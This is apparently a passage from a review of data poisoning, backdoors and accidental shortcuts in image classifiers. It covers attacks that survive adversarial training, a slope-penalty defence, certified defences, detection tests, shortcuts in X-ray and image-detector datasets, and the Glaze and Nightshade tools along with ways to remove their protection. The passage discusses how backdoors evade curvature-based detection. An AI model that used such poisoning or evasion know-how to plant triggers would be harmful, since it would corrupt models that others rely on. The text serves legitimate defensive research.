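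The attacker can also choose perturbations to withstand adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a budget of ε is enough to make a dataset linearly separable, a budget of ε + η can keep it separable under every change of size η that the defender might try. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is enough for almost perfect separation. Perturbations of 16/255 can therefore leave a simple shortcut in place even when the defender trains with 8/255, though the theorem shows only that such perturbations exist. Error-minimising noise is not designed to have this property, which is why adversarial training with half the attacker's budget could defeat it.

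Several attacks target adversarial training. In 2023, Wen and colleagues introduced one called EntF in response to the claim that adversarial training is a principled defence. When Zhu and colleagues trained a network on EntF data, it reached 83.1% accuracy without any defence, 73.6% with adversarial training and 90.8% with strong augmentation alone. That adversarial training lowered accuracy is consistent with the bound, because an attack can make the bound useless by keeping the worst-case loss high.

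Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained VGG-19 networks adversarially with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was about 85% on clean CIFAR-10 data, similar on data with error-maximising noise, and 72.4% with error-minimising noise. It fell to 51.1% with robust error-minimising noise, which its designers had computed against an adversarially trained network, and to 12.2% with One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes a single pixel in each photograph. A one-pixel change can span the whole brightness range, so a budget of a few 255ths does not cover it. One-Pixel Shortcut also accounts for the low average for adversarial training in the table above. Without it, the average would be 84.0%, slightly above that of JPEG.

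### A slope penalty against mislabelled triggers

Random input noise acts roughly like Bishop's penalty on slopes, which a trainer can also add directly. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies whether adding the penalty weakens backdoors. The attacker adds a trigger to a few training images and changes their labels, so this is not clean-label poisoning.

The theory uses kernel ridge regression, which serves as a model of very wide neural networks. The output for an input x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training inputs:

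f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The similarity k is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for inputs much further apart than the length ℓ. The trained weights α solve (K + nλI)α = y, where K holds the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, I is the identity matrix, y is the vector of labels and λ sets the strength of the ridge penalty.

Suppose the attacker places m nearly identical examples with the trigger at a point ζ and gives them all the wrong label y_t. For a test input at distance r from ζ, Granziol derives the change in the output:

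Δf = y_t · exp(−r² / 2ℓ²) · m / (nλ + m)

The squared slope of the output at the same input is

(r² / ℓ⁴) · (Δf)²

Some detection methods look for a direction in which the loss curves unusually sharply, and the squared slope is the part of this curvature that points toward the poison. The two formulas explain why an attack can succeed without producing enough curvature to detect. While m is small, doubling it doubles the change in output but quadruples the squared slope, so the attack takes effect before the curvature becomes detectable. The distance r between the test image and the poison matters even more. With ℓ = 1, y_t = 1 and m = nλ, the cluster changes the output by 0.30 at r = 1, and the squared slope is 0.092. At r = 0.1, the output changes by 0.50, but the squared slope is only 0.0025. The slope is small there because the change in output peaks at the poison and is almost flat around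 that peak, which is where a triggered test image lies if it is almost a copy of the poison.

Granziol calls such attacks provably undetectable by these methods, but the calculation covers only the part of the curvature that comes from the slope. The squared-error loss also has a part equal to (f − y) times the second derivative of f. In the example, if y is the attacker's label, this part is about 0.25 in every direction near ζ, a hundred times the squared slope. The total curvature therefore vanishes only if the model fits the wrong label almost perfectly. However, because the second part is about the same in every direction, it would not reveal what the trigger looks like.

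Deep networks may create near-copies themselves, because training tends to pull the last hidden layer's features for examples with the same label towards one point. When Granziol poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, adding the trigger to images from the other nine classes reduced the distance between their features and the target class's average from 5.1–6.2 to 1.1–1.8.

The defence adds (κ/2)‖∇L‖² to the loss, where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the input and κ sets the strength. In the kernel model, this damps rapid changes in the output most. A wave of frequency ω with kernel weight s keeps a fraction

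s / (s + λ + κω²)

of its height. With s = 1 and λ = 0.1, waves of frequency 1 and 10 each keep 91% without the penalty. With κ = 0.1, the slow wave keeps 83% but the fast one only 9%. The penalty cannot tell whether a rapid change comes from a trigger or from a real difference between classes, so it suppresses both. The sum of the fractions measures how many independent patterns the model can fit, and here it falls from 1.82 to 0.92. Granziol proves that this capacity always falls, and the training error always rises, as κ increases. In a linear model, the penalty only adds to the ridge penalty and has no preference for damping fast changes.

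His explanation of why the penalty stops near-copies contains a slip. He shows that the penalty acts like a larger ℓ and concludes that it is then harder for poison to be close to the test image relative to ℓ. But a larger ℓ makes r/ℓ smaller, so the condition is easier to meet. More plausibly, a larger ℓ makes the clean images count as similar to the triggered one too, and their correct labels outweigh those of the cluster. His formulas leave out this influence. He also derives that the penalty shrinks the largest slopes exponentially during training, but that calculation omits the effect of the main loss.

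Granziol's experiments used a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an L-shaped mark as the trigger and up to 3% of images poisoned. A stronger penalty lowered both the attack's success rate and the accuracy on clean images. Random crops and mirror images alone did not stop the attack, but combining them with the penalty meant the attacker had to poison a much larger share of the data to succeed.

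The table shows results with augmentation and 2% poison. "Success" is how often the trigger produced the attacker's class. The paper does not name the dataset for these figures, but the accuracies suggest CIFAR-10.

| Penalty strength κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
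| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The strongest penalty nearly eliminated the attack after 90 epochs but lowered accuracy considerably. Training for 450 epochs recovered four points of accuracy and brought most of the attack back. Granziol concludes that longer training improves the trade-off, but the improvement is small: accuracy was 1.4 points higher at an attack success rate of 82%, and no higher at about 71%. These results do not support his claim to have produced the first networks immune to poisoning. A theorem about one penalty also does not show that every defence must reduce what a model can fit.

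In these runs, the training program could also add the trigger to an image on one use and leave it out on the next, so an attacker would need control of that program. When the triggers were fixed in the stored dataset, the attack succeeded slightly less often. The penalty also lowered the success of an attack whose trigger warps the image almost invisibly, and by more than it lowered accuracy.

### Certificates for poisoned training data

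Randomised smoothing can guarantee that a prediction will withstand changes to the training data, as well as changes to the test input. To protect against training-data changes, the trainer draws many random versions of the dataset, trains a model on each, and takes a vote among their predictions for a test input. If the winning class leads by enough, no change to the dataset within stated limits could have produced a different winner. The guarantee applies to one test input at a time, and a prediction that it covers can still be wrong.

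Earlier methods either added noise to the whole dataset or used bagging, which trains each model on a small random sample. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines the two and can also change labels at random. Its framework lets the trainer set four separate limits: how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far they can move each one, whether they can change its label, and how far they can move the test input, for example by adding a trigger. The framework assumes the attacker can replace examples but not add or delete them.

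Noise alone would have to be strong enough to ruin the training data. MNIST contains 60,000 handwritten training digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes 1% of them by a Euclidean distance of 1 each, the combined change to the dataset is √600 ≈ 24, and the noise would need a standard deviation of about that size to hide it. Bagging, which trains each of many models on a random sample of the data and combines their predictions, helps because a sample of 100 digits contains only one altered digit on average.

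The benefit of adding noise to bagging follows from a simplified version of the calculation by Rose and Oprea. If a sample contains s altered examples, each moved by at most ε, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then the alteration can change the probability of any outcome by at most

2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the share of a standard Gaussian below the given value. Averaging over the possible numbers of altered digits in a sample of 100, with 1% altered and ε = σ, gives 0.29. The attacker can take at most 29 percentage points of the vote from the winner and give at most 29 to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 58 points is safe. With ε = 2σ, the required lead rises to 96 points, and with ε = 4σ it exceeds 100. Without noise, the trainer has to assume that every sample with an altered digit votes as the attacker wishes. That applies to 63% of the samples, so no lead would be enough.

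Rose and Oprea used tighter measures than this one but found the same dependence on distance. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, adding noise to bagging considerably increased the share of poisoned data they could certify against when ε was 1, but gave almost no advantage when ε was 2. For CIFAR-10 they used σ = 0.35 and, in the backdoor tests, ε = 0.5. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a length of 1.74, about five times σ, so noise would probably add little protection against it.

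The certificates hold only when a small share of the training set is poisoned. In a task with only the digits 1 and 7, where the attacker could move both training and test images by a length of 1, the method certified more than 45% of test images as correct and stable with 2% of the training set poisoned. A program that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, and poisoning could not affect it. Adding noise to the whole dataset gave no useful certificate beyond 0.5% poisoning. When attackers could also change labels, random changes to both pixels and labels extended the certificates on this task to 3.5% of the training set. In the tasks with ten classes, label noise did not improve on bagging because it destroyed too much information.

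Nothing comparable covers a dataset in which every image is altered, because every sample would then contain only poisoned images. The method also requires a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. Smoothing and random augmentation also depend on a random-number generator, which an attacker may be able to compromise (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, *One RNG to Rule Them All*, 2026).

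### Detecting altered data

A trainer who could detect poisoning could avoid the drawbacks of a defence when the data is clean. The simplest test, a linear probe, involves training a linear classifier on the suspect photographs. Clean CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to separate linearly, so a very good fit suggests that someone has added a signal that is easy to learn. Unlike the earlier tests on perturbations alone, this one does not need the original photographs.

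Zhu and colleagues found that a linear classifier fitted 46.5% of the labels on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 99.99% with sample-wise error-minimising noise and 82.5% with error-maximising noise. They treated any dataset above 70% as poisoned. Hapuarachchi and Xiong obtained similar results, but found that the test could not distinguish autoregressive noise from clean data, because the classifier fitted 48.8% of the labels with the noise and 48.0% without it.

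The probe also missed other attacks on CIFAR-100. It fitted only 37.4% of the labels with error-maximising noise, compared with 31.7% on clean data. A two-layer network detected this attack easily, reaching 83.3% on the same poisoned data and 26.5% on the clean data. But the network can fail if the trainer applies strong augmentation first. With this augmentation on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured 27.3% with error-minimising noise and 27.4% without the noise.

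Their other test trains a network on photographs with the large brightness shift described above, then measures its accuracy on unshifted photographs from the same dataset. High accuracy is suspicious, because the shift should have made the real features less useful. This test does detect autoregressive noise, with accuracies of 91% and 99.8% for the two directions of the shift, compared with 49% and 42% for clean data.

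Both tests judge the dataset as a whole and do not identify the altered images. With the brightness test, Zhu and colleagues detected all five attacks they tried on partly poisoned data when at least 60% of the photographs were altered, but only two at 40%. A targeted attack that alters 1% of the data would almost certainly escape detection. The 70% threshold also depends on the task. Granziol reports that linear models classify MNIST digits with 85% to 90% accuracy, so the linear probe would label that dataset poisoned even when it is clean.

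For backdoors, Granziol computes the direction in input space along which the loss curves most and displays it as an image. In strongly poisoned networks, this image shows the trigger. For the warping trigger, which is hard to see by eye, it showed a grid when only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned. For the L-shaped mark, the attack began to work at smaller shares of poison than were needed for the mark to appear. At larger shares, the attack still worked, but the mark sometimes moved from the direction of greatest curvature to the second or third. A trainer who uses this method should therefore inspect several directions, and cannot take the absence of a visible trigger as evidence that the network is clean.

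## Label-linked perturbations found in real datasets

Scanners, photographers and file formats can introduce label-linked signals into training data without any intent to mislead a model. Some of these signals are easy to see once someone looks for them, while others are as faint as a designed perturbation.

### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

The best-documented case comes from medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, and its labelling software also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

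The researchers trained a standard image network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH and kept X-rays from Indiana for an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

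A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the internal test, because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections and the NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia.

A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart, and a second network did so for more than 99.9% of the test images from both. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left and right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspect that differences in scanning, processing or compression explain this, but could not determine which of these mattered.

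Similar signals exist within a single hospital. A network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted brightness. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

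In the natural data, the hospital signal seems mainly to have inflated the inside score. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 does not prove that the signal also made the network worse at recognising pneumonia. When tested only on Mount Sinai images, the network scored 0.805, almost the same as a network trained only on that hospital's images (0.802). It also did no worse on Indiana's images than networks trained on a single hospital.

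Zech and colleagues provided better evidence of harm with a controlled experiment. They built five datasets, each with 20,000 patients split evenly between two hospitals. In every dataset 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC inside | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
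| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every X-ray was genuine, and no attacker was involved. The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on X-rays from the training hospitals and the lower it tended to score on those from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each score there is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction, but all four unbalanced datasets gave a lower Indiana score than the balanced one.

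*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a similar failure. Its models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. The researchers expected fewer accidental signals in a dataset from a single region, but models trained on such a dataset also did well on X-rays from that dataset and poorly on X-rays from elsewhere.

### A source tag in photographs of horses

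PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Its organisers gathered the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Horse pictures on Flickr very often carried a copyright mark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had one near the bottom edge.

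Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the tag by computing heatmaps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to a classifier's answer. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method based on statistics of small image patches. The two scored almost equally on horses, at 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100, although the Fisher vector classifier scored far lower on average over all 20 categories. For some horse pictures, its heatmap highlighted the tag instead of the horse.

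The researchers then edited pictures to check this explanation. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it "horse". These edits establish that the classifier relied on the tag, but they don't measure how much accuracy it would lose on pictures from another source. The ordinary test could not measure this either, because about a fifth of the horse pictures in the test set also had the tag.

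The tag acted as a backdoor trigger, though nobody had planted it. Only some horse pictures had the tag, but the classifier could recognise many of the others from clues such as riders and hurdles, so its accuracy did not collapse. The tag could still make it mistake a picture of something else for a horse.

The deep network did not use the tag, probably because it had already learned about animals from the much larger ImageNet collection. But it learned a different shortcut. The training program made each picture square by repeating the pixels at its edges, which usually gave aeroplane pictures smooth strips of blue sky. The network used these strips as evidence of an aeroplane, and changing the padding method strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only with a program that grouped similar heatmaps.

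### Compression in collections of real and generated images

Compression is the closest accidental equivalent of a designed perturbation, because it can make small, barely noticeable changes throughout an image. JPEG files discard some fine detail, and a quality setting of up to 100 determines how much. PNG files keep every pixel value exactly.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset used to train programs that distinguish real photographs from computer-generated pictures. The real photographs were JPEG files, mostly of quality 96, while the generated pictures were PNG files. Several other datasets had the same difference. A program could therefore separate the two classes by detecting traces of JPEG compression.

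Detectors trained on GenImage were almost perfect on pictures from the generator used in training. But when Grommelt and colleagues compressed the test pictures at quality 95, accuracy averaged over all combinations of training and test generators was 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The detectors classified most of the compressed generated pictures as real.

This could have happened because compression erased the generators' traces. To rule that out, the researchers compressed real PNG portraits, which contain no such traces, to several quality levels. A detector classified 80.5% of the uncompressed portraits as real, 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60, so compression itself made it more likely to classify a picture as real.

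Training new detectors on pictures that all had quality 96 raised average accuracy on the test pictures of quality 95 to 67.2%. Picture size was a second shortcut in the collection, because each generator produces pictures of one fixed size while real photographs vary. Matching both compression and size raised average accuracy across generators from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. Most of this gain probably came from matching size, since matching compression alone brought only a marginal improvement on uncompressed test data.

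*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a compression shortcut in its own test collection. In a check of 250 images per class, all the real images shared one set of JPEG settings and all the generated ones shared another, so the file header alone could separate them. It is therefore unclear how much of one detector's AUC of 0.9961 came from recognising generated content.

Such differences are hard to remove afterwards. In the dataset of *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the real images were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. Converting the generated images to WebP weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. Saving everything as JPEG could have created a new shortcut, because the generated images would contain traces of two matching rounds of JPEG compression.

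The same difference can distort tests of detectors that need no training. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that one such detector scored better on GenImage under heavy compression, and traces this to the file formats. *BIAS-ID* (2026) recommends examining a detector's raw scores as well as its accuracy. It found that compression shifted the scores of one detector, AIDE, towards "real", and warns that such a detector's answers depend mostly on the compression level.

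Video collections have similar faults. A video file stores some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames, and it records the type of each frame. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, separated real from generated clips in four collections using only the number of frames of each type, with AUCs from 0.84 to almost 1. After they encoded all the clips the same way and equalised their length, the AUC was still 0.61 to 0.63 in three of the four collections.

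Detectors that use only the pictures do not have access to these counts, but they may pick up other traces of a clip's source. One detector, ReStraV, repeats frames if a clip has fewer than 12 per second. In the GenVidBench collection, most generated clips were below this rate and the real ones were above it. When Cakiroglu and colleagues converted every clip to 8 frames per second, ReStraV's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.60. Its features separated two sources of real clips almost as well, with an AUC of 0.59.

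The researchers also simulated using such detectors on footage from elsewhere. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the real clips in its own training collection. With four sets of features, the detectors then flagged at least 15% of the real clips in at least one other collection, and in the worst case all of them. Choosing a new threshold on real clips from the new source brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the detectors then missed more generated clips.

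### Glaze and Nightshade

Some data owners add perturbations on purpose. Anyone can fine-tune (further train) a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion on a few of an artist's works so that it imitates the artist's style. *Glaze* (2023) introduced a tool that adds faint changes to artworks before the artist publishes them. According to the paper, a model trained on the altered works learns to produce pictures in a style recognisably different from the artist's.

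Stable Diffusion converts each picture into a shorter list of numbers and learns from these lists. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) explains that Glaze alters a picture so that its list corresponds to a picture in another style. This resembles the feature-matching attack of Shafahi and colleagues, with the artist's name or the caption in place of the class label.

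*Nightshade* (2023) presents a more aggressive tool, a practical attack on what a model produces for particular prompts, so it is aimed at people who train general models on pictures from the web. The paper suggests that such tools could encourage them to negotiate licences with the pictures' owners. Nightshade would not have to work every time to do this, as long as it made unlicensed pictures risky or expensive to use.

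By 2025, people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. Downloads are a poor measure of exposure because they don't show how many pictures people altered or how many of those pictures ended up in a training set.

### Tests of removal

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. They assumed a forger could find only altered pictures. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures and generated new ones from ten prompts. Online workers then compared each result with an imitation based on the artist's unaltered works, judging quality and style. The workers would prefer the imitation based on altered works about half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

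Raters preferred the imitation trained on Glaze-protected art in 30% of comparisons, even though the forger had done nothing to remove the protection. The evaluation by Glaze's makers implied a rate of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning program, which an artist cannot control.

The most effective way to remove the protection was to add Gaussian noise to each altered picture and then apply a program that enlarges and denoises pictures. With this method, the median preference rate per artist was at least about 40% for all three tools. It worked about equally well for historical and contemporary artists, with rates of 42.2% and 43.5%. This answers an objection from Glaze's makers, who said an earlier removal method had little effect on the protection of less famous artists. Gaussian noise alone also weakened the protection considerably.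 The purifier AVATAR also combines noise with reconstruction.

The study has limits. Its judges were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part, and protection varied greatly among the ten artists tested. But the forger needed only standard tools, most of which existed before the protections did.

Glaze's makers responded with version 2.1, which targets these removal methods. Hönig and colleagues had found version 2.0 ineffective, and they point out that an update cannot protect pictures others have already downloaded. A fixed perturbation has to withstand every removal method a forger may try later.

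Nightshade faces a similar problem. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) altered pictures with the publicly available tools and trained a program to recognise and remove the pattern the tools leave. It detected 99.98% of the pictures altered with Nightshade and wrongly flagged no unaltered ones. They report that it also removed the perturbations effectively, and that one model can recognise pictures altered by different tools.

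A company that discards every flagged picture protects its model, but it also leaves the artist's work out of the training set, which may be what the artist wanted. If the company can remove the perturbation instead, it can train on the picture, and the artist loses that protection. New versions of the tools may leave different patterns, but anyone who can download them can make new examples and retrain the detector.

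### The share of altered data

Accidental signals can appear in a larger share of the data than few attackers could alter. Practically every X-ray in the study by Zech and colleagues contained marks of its hospital, and the real photographs in GenImage were all JPEG files. In laboratory experiments, error-minimising noise destroyed accuracy only when it covered all or nearly all of the training data. The horse tag appeared in about a fifth of the images in one class, the same share that the InvLBA backdoor needed.

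An artist can alter every new picture, but older copies usually remain online. Hönig and colleagues note that pictures with weak or no protection make imitation much easier.

The share of altered pictures in the training sets of large image generators is unknown. If each of nine million downloads had led to ten altered pictures, and all of them had entered a training set of five billion, they would make up 1.8% of it. That is far too little for an availability attack on the whole model, but more than the 0.05% to 1% that gradient matching used to change a single prediction. An attack on one prompt, however, depends on the share of altered pictures among those that match the prompt. If a style or subject is rare, a few artists could supply a large part of those pictures.

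### Harm to models in use

None of these cases confirms that small perturbations in training data have harmed a commercial model. The X-ray networks and image detectors were research models, and Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned an openly available generator themselves. The chatbot Tay and the manipulated image search were public systems, but neither case involved small perturbations.

Even if there were no public reports of such harm, that would be weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Companies seldom publish their training data or explain why a training run failed. To attribute a failure to a perturbation, they would also need a comparable model trained on clean data, and a targeted attack or backdoor might not lower test accuracy enough for anyone to investigate. The organisers and users of a public collection of fewer than 10,000 pictures overlooked the horse tag for years, even though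 it was visible to the naked eye. But reports would also be absent if altered pictures were too rare to matter or if companies filtered them out before training.
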